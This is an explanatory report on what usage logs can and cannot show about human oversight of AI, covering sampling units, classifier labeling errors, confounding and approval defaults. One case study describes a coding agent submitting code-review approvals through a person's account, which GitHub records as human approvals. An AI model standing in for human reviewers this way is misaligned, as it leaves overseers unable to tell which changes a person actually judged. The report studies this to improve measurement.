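# What usage logs can and cannot reveal about human oversight of AI

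## What do usage logs record, and what would count as oversight?

A usage log is a software product's record of how it is used. For a product built on an AI model, the log contains users' messages and clicks, the model's replies and actions, and the time of each. Companies that sell AI systems now publish statistics from these logs, including some about human oversight, which is the work people do to notice, judge and correct what an AI system says or does. For example, a company may report how often users interrupt an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools, such as by editing files or running commands) or approve what it proposes to do. People who cite these figures usually want to know what leads users to check AI output, or whether the checking catches mistakes.

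### Kinds of log and units of analysis

Chat transcripts are the most familiar kind of usage log. A user's message and the reply to it make a turn, a series of turns makes a conversation, and one user may have hundreds of conversations. An analyst can count turns, conversations or users, and the choice changes the result. Suppose two users have ten conversations with an AI in total. In nine, the user sends two messages and never questions an answer's accuracy. In the tenth, the user sends 22 messages, eight of which ask for a source. These eight checks make up 20% of user messages but appear in only 10% of conversations. If one user had the long conversation and the other had the rest, half of the users checked.

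Published data has the same problem. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, but for some analyses it used up to six messages per user instead. OpenAI later switched to sampling messages directly, which changed some of the reported shares (OpenAI, *Download data and methodology*).

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied public transcripts using a different unit, an answer paired with the user's next message. An answer that drew no reply forms no pair, so the data leave out someone who reads an answer, checks it in a reference book and closes the window. The transcripts also lack clicks on sources and any browsing elsewhere. Every kind of log misses checking done off the platform, such as running code on another machine or asking a colleague.

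Agent session records contain acts of supervision as well as conversation. An agent may issue a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or reject an action before the agent carries it out. The user may also interrupt the agent while it works, or turn on auto-approve, a setting that lets it act without asking about each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It reports the length of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

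The choice of denominator matters even more for agents than for chat. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a week of records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in a sample of 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns and 761 million model calls. At those proportions, one interruption per session would be one in every seven turns, or one in every 56 model calls. Papers also define "session" differently. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a session holds many user requests. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a single execution of the agent, which is closer to what others call a turn, and calls the larger unit a "task". Two rates "per session" may therefore not be comparable.

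Software developers who build products on Anthropic's models send requests through an application programming interface (API), and Anthropic has no reliable way to join those requests into sessions. It therefore analyzed a sample of nearly a million single tool calls, each of which is one use of a software tool by the model. An agent that makes hundreds of small edits counts for far more in such a sample than one that finishes its job in three steps. Anthropic also cannot see whether the customer's own staff review the work afterwards. A classifier, a model that reads and labels each record, found some sign of a human in the loop in 73% of the calls. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because the classifier sometimes found a person where there was none.

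Code repositories, where programmers store successive versions of their software, are another kind of record. *Agentic Much?* (2026) used traces such as commits (saved changes) co-authored by an agent to estimate agent adoption across 129,134 projects. However, a repository preserves the outcome of work and little of the process. Richards and colleagues point out that a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project, does not show which files the agent read or whether it ran the tests. An approval also does not show how much of the change the reviewer read.

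In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) linked session transcripts to the code developers finally committed, so they could measure how much of the agent's code survived. They found the measure hard to interpret because a higher survival rate could mean better code or less scrutiny.

AI companies hold the largest collections of usage logs, and privacy rules limit what even their own researchers can see. Chatterji and colleagues did not read any users' messages, and Liu and colleagues worked from timings, counts and tool names, without prompts or outputs. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups use roughly 250,000 conversations to study their own questions, but the groups received only categories and percentages. The company acknowledges that mislabeled conversations are hard to catch when nobody can read them.

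Researchers can read the conversations in public collections, but the people in those collections are an unusual population. The transcripts that Biswas and Lin used came from people who had shared their conversations or agreed to their collection, and the developers in SWE-chat had installed a logging tool. Richards and colleagues didn't need people to opt in because they gathered agent logs that GitHub displays publicly, but their data cover only public projects, and nearly all of the sessions come from one agent.

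### Feeling careful, checking, and catching the error

A tenant asks a chatbot how much notice she must give to end her lease. It answers two months, and she checks the answer. "Oversight" could mean that she felt she had been careful, that she looked up the rule, or that she found the true period is three months and corrected her letter. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, call these perceived, behavioral and effective oversight. They measured perceived oversight by asking people how confident and how thorough they had been, behavioral oversight by recording actions such as inspecting code or running extra tests, and effective oversight by recording whether people fixed an error the researchers had planted.

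The three diverged in their laboratory study, in which 36 people worked with a coding agent. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden planted error, participants did some checking beyond the one test that the study required. They fixed the error in 28. The researchers had confidence ratings for 43 failures, and 34 of those ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. The tasks were short and the errors artificial, so the proportions may not carry over to ordinary work, but the study shows that people can check often and still often fail to fix the error.

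A usage log normally doesn't record how careful the user felt. It gives only partial evidence of checking, and the labels can mislead. Suppose the tenant reads the law on a government website. If the website confirms the answer and she moves on to her next question, Biswas and Lin's scheme labels her message "accepting". If she returns to tell the chatbot that the period is three months, the label is "challenging". They use "checking" only when the user asks the chatbot for evidence, an explanation or confirmation. Their labels accurately describe the transcript, and they state that a visible challenge or request does not establish that a check succeeded.

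Effective oversight is even harder to identify from a log, because doing so requires knowing whether the answer was wrong. If the model's answer of two months was right, a diligent tenant has nothing to correct and a careless one comes to no harm. A count of corrections therefore depends on both the users' skill and the model's error rate. To separate the two, someone has to establish the truth independently of the user, by grading the answers or by planting errors in known places.

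### Describing, predicting, and asking what would change

*Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) divides the scientific uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. An analyst who reports the share of tenants who asked the chatbot for a source is describing the log. Using the wording of a tenant's first message to forecast whether she will ask is prediction, and the forecast can be accurate even if the analyst doesn't know why she asks. Estimating how many more tenants would fact-check if every answer carried a link to the law is counterfactual prediction, because it concerns conditions that differ from those recorded in the log.

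A designer who wants to know what a new link would accomplish needs counterfactual prediction, which requires stronger assumptions than ordinary forecasting, as *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) explains. Two versions of the tenant's conversation could be identical up to the answer, which includes a link in only one of them. Y₁ is whether she fact-checks with the link (1 if she does, 0 if not), and Y₀ is whether she does so without it. The causal effect of the link on her is Y₁ − Y₀, but the log can only ever hold one of the two values, which is why the stronger assumptions are needed.

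Analysts therefore compare different people. If L = 1 marks conversations with a link and L = 0 those without, and E stands for an average, the difference they observe has two parts:

E[Y₁ | L = 1] − E[Y₀ | L = 0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | L = 1] + (E[Y₀ | L = 1] − E[Y₀ | L = 0])

The first term on the right is the average effect of the link in the conversations that had one. The term in brackets is the difference in checking that would have existed between the two groups if neither had links. A log is enough to calculate the total on the left, but separating it into these two terms requires further assumptions.

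### Confounders, reverse causation and selection bias

A confounder influences two things and so makes them move together even though neither causes the other. For example, a tenant who is about to send her letter has more at stake than one who is just curious, so she may both phrase her question in a way that gets a link in the answer and be more willing to fact-check that answer.

A hypothetical example shows how much a confounder can matter. Suppose tenants who have a letter to send fact-check 40% of the time and those who are just curious do so 10% of the time, whether or not they get a link. If letter-writers account for two-thirds of the conversations with links and one-third of those without, the log will show checking in 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. The bracketed part of the equation accounts for the entire gap of ten percentage points, and the link has no effect.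 An analyst who knew the stakes could compare users with similar stakes, but logs often lack the relevant facts. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a study of public chat logs, lists users' prior knowledge and motivation among the things its data do not capture.

In reverse causation, the supposed effect is actually the cause. The tenant may check an answer by asking to see the law, and receive a link because she asked. An analyst who knows only that the conversation contains a check and a link may conclude that the link prompted the check.

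Selection bias is distortion that occurs when some of the cases of interest are more likely than others to end up in the data. If tenants are more likely to post a conversation online when they catch the chatbot in a mistake, a collection of shared conversations will make fact-checking look more common and more successful than it is.

Logs can also overrepresent work that users kept. SWE-chat includes a session only if the developer commits the work, so sessions whose output was thrown away may never appear. Baumann and colleagues calculated that their average success score of 73.2 out of 100 would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions were missing because developers had abandoned them, and those sessions deserved a score of zero.

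Studying only flagged cases creates a related problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares serious unintended harm in sessions with manual approval and in sessions where a classifier reviewed the agent's actions. The company's safety pipeline had flagged all of these sessions, which came from accounts that had opted in to data use. The share of flagged sessions with real harm depends partly on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags. If the pipeline raised more false alarms in one mode, the harm rates would differ even if the two modes were equally safe.

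### Approval defaults and oversight rules

Companies already use log figures to support decisions about how people supervise AI. In February 2026 Anthropic used its own log figures to advise against rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes, saying such rules create friction without necessarily improving safety. In August it made classifier review the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans, citing among other evidence that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reported that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats in its own automatic review mode.

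Both percentages describe what happened. The choice of a default depends on how many harmful actions would go through without the prompts, which an approval rate does not measure. Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment with paid testers, so its case did not rest on the approval rate alone.

Usage figures often come from the company that sells the product, and much of the published log evidence on oversight comes from Anthropic. Other companies' releases do not always cover the same topics. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and reports mainly who uses ChatGPT and for what. Independent records are therefore valuable. Baumann and colleagues, whose public data include many Claude Code sessions, compared their own counts of interruptions with Anthropic's.

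## Does a logged check mean that a person checked?

A count of checks in a usage log can be too low, because people check AI output in places that the log doesn't cover. It can also be too high, because software can leave the same record as a person's check. If a classifier counts the checks, its mistakes can make the count too high or too low.

### Checks that leave no record

A tenant who checks a chatbot's answer by reading the law on a government website leaves no trace of that check in the chatbot's log. Researchers have to ask people or observe them outside the product to learn how common such checking is.

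Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, published in September 2026, reports interviews with 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses on using AI. An AI interviewer asked them to describe recent work with Anthropic's model Claude and how they had judged its quality. Of the participants, 51% described checking the output against something outside the conversation, such as a source document, their own data, another person or another AI. A minority relied only on reading through the output, whereas Anthropic had expected most people to describe a read-through for obvious errors. For code, people usually ran tests, and for research they compared claims with sources.

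Few of these checks would appear in a chat log. A failed test appears if the user pastes the error message into the conversation, but a test that passes may not appear at all. In ten accounts, the user asked a second AI to check the first one's work. If the second AI belongs to another company, the check is in that company's log, where it may look like any other question.

The participants were unpaid volunteers who wanted to get better at using AI, and most were already experienced. Of the 95 who answered questions about their habits, 63 used AI every day. Only 94 people completed the whole interview. Participants described their own behavior from memory. A model then sorted their accounts into themes, and a person reviewed at least 10% of each theme. Anthropic makes no claim about how common these habits are among all AI users. The 51% is a share of people rather than of answers, so it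 could include someone who checks one report in twenty.

To protect privacy, Anthropic didn't link the interviews to the participants' conversations with Claude. Linking them would have shown how many of the checks people described left a trace in the log. Analysts would need that number to correct a count of logged checks.

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people recruited from technology-oriented online communities, most of them frequent chatbot users. Among the respondents, 67.3% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and 10.5% disagreed. When asked what they always check, 68.0% chose facts, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas.

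In a survey, Pyae found little evidence that people who trust a chatbot's answers double-check them less, so how trusting users seem may be a poor guide to whether they check answers off-platform. The correlation between trust and double-checking was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. When Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every question, the correlation became −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so trusting users may still check slightly less. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each. More than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24, and most were students.

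Browsing records don't depend on people's memories. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let an app track their web browsing. The data for March 2025 contain 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of them produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. Even if all of those clicks were attempts to check the summary, people would have checked it in only about 9% of visits.

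The 1% figure is also an imperfect measure of checking. Pew looked only at the next page each person visited and counted only the first three sources cited in a summary. A person might instead check by running another search or using a different device. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to recover the summaries, which could have changed by then. And a person who opens a source may not compare it with the summary.

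Pyae and Pew measured different things in different people, so the gap between Pyae's 67.3% and Pew's 1% doesn't necessarily mean that people exaggerate how much they check. Pyae asked about information that people were going to act on, whereas Pew counted every visit to a page with a summary, however trivial the search. Someone who saw 50 summaries and checked only the one that mattered could honestly agree with Pyae's statement, but would have checked in only 2% of visits.

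### Approvals submitted through a person's account

Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit analysis software, requires someone other than the author to approve each pull request before it enters the main version of the code. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, examined whether the firm's records show that this happened. The firm made 263 merges between October 3 and October 16, 2026, excluding routine updates by a bot. Every merge had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. In 71 cases (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the account of Manji, the firm's technical lead. GitHub, which hosts the code, recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

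The team intended to work this way. One agent session reviewed colleagues' pull requests, confirmed that the automated tests had passed, and submitted an approval using Manji's login. In 57 of the 71 cases, the change also had markers of an agent's involvement on the engineer's side. GitHub's record would show one person proposing the change and another approving it, although agents were involved in both steps.

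Manji could identify the agent's approvals by matching GitHub's records with transcripts of the agent's sessions saved on Manji's computer. The coding agent, Claude Code, deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. Anyone who relied on GitHub alone would have counted a second person's approval for all 263 merges.

In some of the 71 cases, Manji made the decision and an agent passed it on, and in others Manji left the decision to the agent. Nobody recorded which cases were which, so the number of changes that a person judged is unknown.

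The other 192 merges had approvals from the firm's two engineers, but those records are also ambiguous. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, and that the engineer then examines their findings and decides whether to approve. In that case a person made a judgment, but mostly about the agents' report rather than every line of code.

Records of automated tests can be wrong too. On October 1 a script at Bashi AI read the wrong status field and logged four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth was merged before any test run had started.

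This is a single case from a team of three, reported by the team's technical lead, who directed the agents, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, and chose which incidents to record. The 27% is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. But the same ambiguity can arise wherever agents act through people's accounts. Manji proposes giving agents separate accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use, though the firm had not yet tried this.

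### How Anthropic Insights labels conversations

An approval is at least a distinct event in a log, whereas a check in a chat is text from the user that someone has to recognize as a check. Anthropic's teams do this with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), a tool in which Claude labels the conversations.

*Clio* (2024) and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describe the procedure. Researchers first write a fixed set of questions, called facets, such as "what task is the user working on?" The tool draws a sample of conversations, and Claude reads each one and answers every question about it. The tool then tallies the answers to multiple-choice and numeric questions.

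Open-ended questions need more steps. The tool converts each of Claude's answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm called k-means then groups answers with similar embeddings into clusters, and Claude writes a name and description for each cluster. To protect privacy, the tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.

The three outside groups that used this tool to study Claude conversations in 2026 came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They were free to publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic paid for the runs and could review the write-ups for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that might help people misuse Claude. Anthropic also redacted or removed a few results, including 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, which covered 4.28% of the conversations.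 The samples came only from consumer plans, so they leave out company accounts, where an employer might require staff to review AI output.

The appendix describes several labeling errors. One is that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when there is no basis for it. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is a stationary activity. Similarly, if Claude is asked how the user checked the answer and "did not check" is not an option, it could report checks in conversations that had none.

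Cluster descriptions can also make behavior sound worse than it is. The instructions for writing them favor clear descriptions of harmful behavior, and Claude tends to report a problem when asked to look for one. For example, ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". This could distort a study of oversight if users who reasonably accepted correct answers ended up in a cluster described as careless.

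Small changes in a question's wording can change the results. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over weeks, but outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data.

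Researchers can't catch such mistakes by reading the conversations, so they have to rely on tests of the tool. When Anthropic tested the tool for its 2024 paper, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their cluster. Anthropic cautions that this test covered only topic labels, and that the result should not be used to support labels for the model's behavior or the user's emotions. A label for whether a user checked an answer also describes behavior, so the 3% figure is little evidence that such labels are accurate.

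One of METR's labels was Claude's estimate of how long a task would take a person without AI. METR compared such estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers, and Anthropic reports that the two were correlated. A similar test of a label for checking would need conversations in which someone had independently established whether the user checked.

Each study also draws a fresh random sample from its own period, so researchers can't follow one user over time or see how two studies labeled the same conversation. If the share of conversations with checks rose from one study to the next, the cause might be a change in behavior, different wording, or a different mix of users. For open-ended questions, the tool also forms different clusters each time it runs, even on the same data. Anthropic recommends multiple-choice labels over cluster sizes for measuring how common something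 is.

### Who directs the work, and what happens to the output

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice labels to study who directs the work. They analyzed 249,834 conversations held on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Of the conversations that Claude labeled for this question, 72% received the label "human leads, AI assists", and another 18.2% fell into the two categories in which the AI works alone or with minimal human input.

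The published instructions define the "human leads" label more narrowly than its name suggests. Claude was told to choose it when the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". If a user uploads a spreadsheet, answers one question about it, and accepts whatever comes back, the conversation could count as human-led because the AI needed that input, even though the user never judged the result. The 72% is reasonable evidence that people usually contribute to the work. It doesn't support the stronger statement in Anthropic's summary of the study, that people usually "direct and oversee" it, because none of the options covers whether the user evaluated anything.

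The group had limited means of testing its labels. For each question, the researchers labeled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with a model's. The two agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers then revised the instructions until agreement on those ten reached 100%. Ten conversations are too few to establish accuracy, since a classifier that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 attempts. The perfect score also means less because the researchers revised the instructions to fit the same ten conversations.

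The study also labeled conversations by how users treated Claude's output. The most common label, "adapt", applied to between 46% and 60% of conversations, depending on the stakes. "Direct use", in which the user appears to take the output unchanged, fell from 21% for the least serious tasks to 13% for the most serious.

A transcript shows adaptation if the user asks Claude for revisions, pastes in an edited version or mentions a change they made. It doesn't record what happens after the last message, so a person who sends Claude's draft unaltered, another who rewrites it in a word processor and a third who abandons it could all leave identical transcripts. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that unmodified use is probably less common than their labels suggest, since people may edit the output later. The labels would also overstate unmodified use if some of the conversations labeled "direct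 use" produced output that nobody used.

Anthropic cited the same gap when it introduced its interview tool, saying that its analysis of conversations could not show how people used Claude's outputs afterwards. To measure how people later changed those outputs, researchers would have to ask them or compare the AI's draft with the final document. Baumann and colleagues could make this comparison for code because they had the developers' commits.

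### How much a label can change the result

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, measured how much their classifier's mistakes mattered. They studied 45 sessions in which one developer, Khan, used GitHub Copilot's coding agent. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next, and the agent edited code in 893 of them. The classifier, a set of written rules, labeled one of these episodes "unverified" if it found no check after the last edit.

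The first version of the rules classed 376 episodes, or 42.1%, as "unverified". Khan then inspected a random sample of 30 of them and found that ten contained a check. The rules had missed several kinds of check, such as building the program or making sure that a piece of code would load. After the researchers added these, the share fell to 27.4%. A later version also recognized checks such as opening the edited page in a browser, which lowered the share to 25.1%. In total, the changes to the rules reduced the "unverified" count by 152 episodes for the same set of sessions.

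Standard software tests made up only 4.5% of the checks in the final version, so a classifier that detected only these tests would have missed nearly all the checks. Two studies may report different rates of checking simply because one counts more kinds of check.

The Soei figures describe checks carried out through the agent, so they are a poor measure of human oversight. An episode can avoid the "unverified" label because the agent ran a test, even if the test failed or no person looked at it. If a developer tries out the program by hand, the episode may still count as "unverified". The study covers one developer and one product, so it can't show how common unchecked work is elsewhere.

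### Correcting an observed rate

The effect of labeling errors depends on two properties of the classifier. Its sensitivity is the share of conversations with a check that it labels correctly. Its specificity is the share of conversations without a check that it labels correctly. Together with the true rate of checking, they determine the rate an analyst will observe:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

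Suppose users check in 5% of conversations, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Out of 10,000 conversations, 500 contain a check, and the classifier finds 400 of them. It also wrongly reports a check in 5% of the other 9,500, which adds 475. The observed rate is therefore 8.75% instead of 5%, and more than half of the 875 reported checks never happened.

False reports have so much influence here because so many conversations contain no check. With the same classifier, if the true rate were 20%, the missed checks and false reports would cancel out, and the observed rate would also be 20%. If the true rate were 50%, the observed rate would be 42.5%. An analyst therefore can't tell from the classifier's overall accuracy alone whether an observed rate is too high or too low.

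If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the formula can be rearranged to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75, or 5%.

Another method is to have a person read a random sample of the conversations under each label. Suppose the reader finds a check in 91 of 200 conversations that the classifier labeled as containing one, and in two of 200 that it labeled as containing none. The corrected rate is 8.75% × 91/200 + 91.25% × 2/200, or about 4.9%. This is close to the true rate, but the estimate is sensitive to the number of missed checks found in the second sample. If the reader happens to find five instead of two, the corrected rate is about 6.3%.

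Khan and Kumar used this second method. Khan judged 25 of 30 sampled "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 sampled "verified" labels to be correct. The corrected share of unverified episodes is therefore 25.1% × 25/30 + 74.9% × 1/30, or 23.4%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17.1% to 35.7%, because the samples were small.

The hand-labeled sample should come from the same population as the data it is used to correct. In the example with a true rate of 5%, only 46% of the reported checks are real. With a true rate of 20%, the same classifier would produce reports that are 80% real. If users check more often in WildChat than on Claude.ai, a correction based on WildChat would leave too many false reports in the Claude.ai figure. This error is difficult to avoid because privacy rules let researchers read the public conversations but not the private ones.

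### Errors that differ between groups

Many studies compare rates of checking between groups. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index, for example, tracks 11 behaviors across thousands of conversations. If a classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, its errors shrink the difference between them:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose the true rates are 5% in one group and 15% in the other. The classifier from the earlier example would report 8.75% and 16.25%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5, but the classifier still ranks the two groups in the correct order. Any classifier whose sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 100% would do the same.

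Errors that differ between groups are worse because they can create a gap where none exists or reverse a real one. For example, students and office workers might both check in 5% of conversations, but students often ask for references because they need a bibliography, and the classifier counts some of these requests as checks. Suppose it catches 80% of real checks in both groups but wrongly counts 5% of office workers' other conversations and 10% of students'. The measured rate will then be 8.75% for office workers and 13.5% for students. A larger sample would make this false difference look more certain. Researchers need a hand-labeled sample from each group to detect the problem.

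The same issue affects Anthropic's figures on human involvement in AI agents' work. Anthropic found signs of a person in 73% of tool calls overall, 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, and 67% of calls for highly complex ones. All three figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when nobody was involved, but was nearly always right when it labeled a call as involving nobody.

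If the classifier never missed a person and made false reports equally often for both kinds of task, the true gap would be larger than the published 20 points. For example, if it falsely reported a person in 20% of the calls that involved nobody, the true rates would be about 84% and 59%.

But false reports may be more common for simple tasks. Anthropic explains that a record can contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a user whose message an AI system is moderating. Moderating a short message is probably a simple task. If many of the simple calls are like this, the true gap between simple and complex tasks is smaller than it appears.

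Labeling errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap. Again assuming that the classifier never misses a person, it would have to falsely report one in at least 61% of the simple calls that involved nobody, even if it made no false reports on complex tasks. Anthropic says such errors happened "sometimes", which suggests a lower rate, so at least part of the difference is probably real. However, customers may review complex work more thoroughly after the agent has finished, and these figures would not include that review.

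## Why do some conversations contain more checking than others?

Even if a classifier labeled every conversation correctly, the labels would not explain why users check in some conversations and not in others. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that users question Claude more often in conversations where they refine its work, and less often when Claude produces something that looks finished. Both findings are correlations with several possible explanations.

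### The AI Fluency Index

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from January 20 to 26, 2026. A screener removed greetings, test messages and small talk, leaving substantive conversations with several exchanges. Eleven classifiers, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, then labeled every conversation yes or no on one question each, such as whether the user checked a fact.

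The 11 behaviors come from a list of 24 that two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, developed with Anthropic to describe safe and effective use of AI. The other 13, such as being honest about AI's role in a piece of work, happen outside the chat, where the classifiers cannot detect them. Anthropic considers some of these 13 among the most consequential.

Three of the 11 behaviors involve evaluating Claude's output: checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning, and identifying context that Claude might lack. The most common behavior was iteration, which means building on earlier exchanges to refine the work instead of accepting the first response. The Index also compares conversations with and without artifacts, which are finished-looking products, such as documents, apps or pieces of code, that the AI makes in the conversation. The table gives the percentage of conversations that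 contained each behavior.

| Behavior | All | With iteration | Without iteration | With artifacts | Without artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | 85.7 | – | – | 94.1 | 84.5 |
| Clarifies goal | 51.1 | 54.5 | 30.9 | 64.0 | 49.3 |
| Provides examples | 41.1 | 44.4 | 21.8 | 52.9 | 39.5 |
| Specifies format | 30.0 | 32.4 | 16.1 | 42.8 | 28.3 |
| Identifies missing context | 20.3 | 22.8 | 5.7 | 15.8 | 21.0 |
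| Questions reasoning | 15.8 | 17.9 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Checks facts | 8.7 | not given | not given | 5.5 | 9.2 |

Most rates varied by only a few percentage points between days and between six languages, so one odd day is unlikely to have produced the results. The labels could still be wrong, because a classifier that makes the same mistakes every day also gives stable figures. The Index doesn't compare its 11 labels with a human reader's judgments.

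Anthropic states other limits. People who used Claude in one week of January 2026 were probably early adopters already comfortable with AI. A yes-or-no label misses partial or arguable cases. Users may compare an answer with their own knowledge without typing anything. The relationships are correlations, which could reflect a common factor such as task complexity.

### Why questioning goes with iteration

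Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the 8,424 conversations with iteration and in 3.2% of the 1,406 without it, so questioning was 5.6 times as common with iteration. The 3.2% is only about 45 conversations, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

When a tenant uses a chatbot to write to her landlord, iteration and checking could occur together for four reasons. Rereading the letter after each redraft may lead her to doubt the notice period and check it. Or she may notice an error first, then challenge the answer and send more messages until it is fixed. High stakes could also lead her both to refine the letter and to question it. Finally, a longer conversation gives her more chances to check, even if she is no more inclined to do so at any given moment.

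The two labels also overlap. If the tenant replies that two months can't be right and asks for a new draft, she has questioned the answer and refined the work in one message. Such messages may be common. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages in WildChat, the public chat collection, and classed 26.5% of them as "re-attempts with feedback", meaning the user tries again and comments on the previous answer. These make up more than a third of user messages after the opening one.

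The overlap matters because a challenge can cause a conversation to be counted as iterative. The Index's percentages imply that about 97% of conversations where users questioned Claude's reasoning included iteration, compared with about 84% of those where they didn't. These figures support the claim that questioning leads to iteration as much as the claim that iteration leads to questioning.

Some of the other behaviors in the table suggest that iteration and questioning have a common cause. Users clarified their goal in 54.5% of conversations with iteration and 30.9% of those without. Iteration is unlikely to have caused this difference, because users normally clarify their goal before they ask for help. A more demanding task or a more careful user could explain it, and could also raise the rate of questioning. But these factors may not explain all of the difference in questioning, because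 clarified goals were only 1.8 times as common with iteration.

People differ greatly in how often they check. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne showed 199 people a chatbot's answers to six factual questions and used a browser extension to record which other pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 consulted a source other than an AI for every question, and 63 never did. In the researchers' statistical models, checking differed very widely between people and hardly at all between questions. All the questions were short and factual, so the study provides little evidence about how the type of task affects checking. If habitual checkers also tend to iterate, the two behaviors will appear together in logs even if neither causes the other.

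### More turns, more chances

The effect of length is easy to calculate. If a user has the same chance *p* of questioning the AI at every turn, independently of earlier turns, the chance of at least one question in *n* turns is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a user has a 2% chance of asking a question on each turn, the chance that a conversation contains at least one is 5.9% over three turns (1 − 0.98³) and 26% over 15 turns (1 − 0.98¹⁵). The longer conversation is more than four times as likely to contain a question, even though iterating has not changed the user's inclination to ask one.

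If users were equally likely to question an answer at every opportunity, Anthropic's 3.2% and 17.9% would result if conversations with iteration had about six times as many opportunities. They wouldn't need to be extremely long. A user's opening message comes before any answer, so a conversation with two user messages has one opportunity and one with seven has six. Anthropic didn't publish conversation lengths, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap they explain. Longer conversations also contain more text that a classifier could mistake for a question about the reasoning.

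*PersonaForge* (2026) analyzed agent sessions to build realistic simulated users. It found that users signaled errors in 38.7% of sessions with several turns, 19.4 times the share in single-turn sessions. Most of that ratio probably follows from how the researchers defined the two groups, since a user who sends only one message can't respond to what the agent does with it.

In real conversations, the chance of checking varies from turn to turn. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled the user messages in 109 public conversations by whether they gave feedback on the previous answer. In the LMSYS conversations, where people try out and compare chatbots, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, while 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward did. In the WildChat conversations, feedback was common from the second message.

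This feedback was mostly negative, but the category is broader than checking because it includes rephrasing a request or asking for missing information. The rise in LMSYS could mean that people become more critical as a conversation goes on. It could also mean that people who liked the first answer had already left by the fifth message, in which case dissatisfaction made the conversations long.

Researchers who study online advertising face a similar problem, known as activity bias. Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2011), in *Here, there, and everywhere*, showed that correlated online behaviors can lead researchers to overestimate the effects of advertising. People have to be online to see an online ad, and people who are online are also more likely to search, register or buy something there. Those who saw the ad will therefore do more of these things than those who didn't, even if the ad has no effect.

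Chat users are also more active in some sessions than in others. The tenant may explain her goal, paste in an example, ask for three redrafts and question a date in one session, but ask only one thing in another. Across many users, this variation will make every behavior appear related to every other, and all the behaviors Anthropic compared were indeed more common in conversations with iteration.

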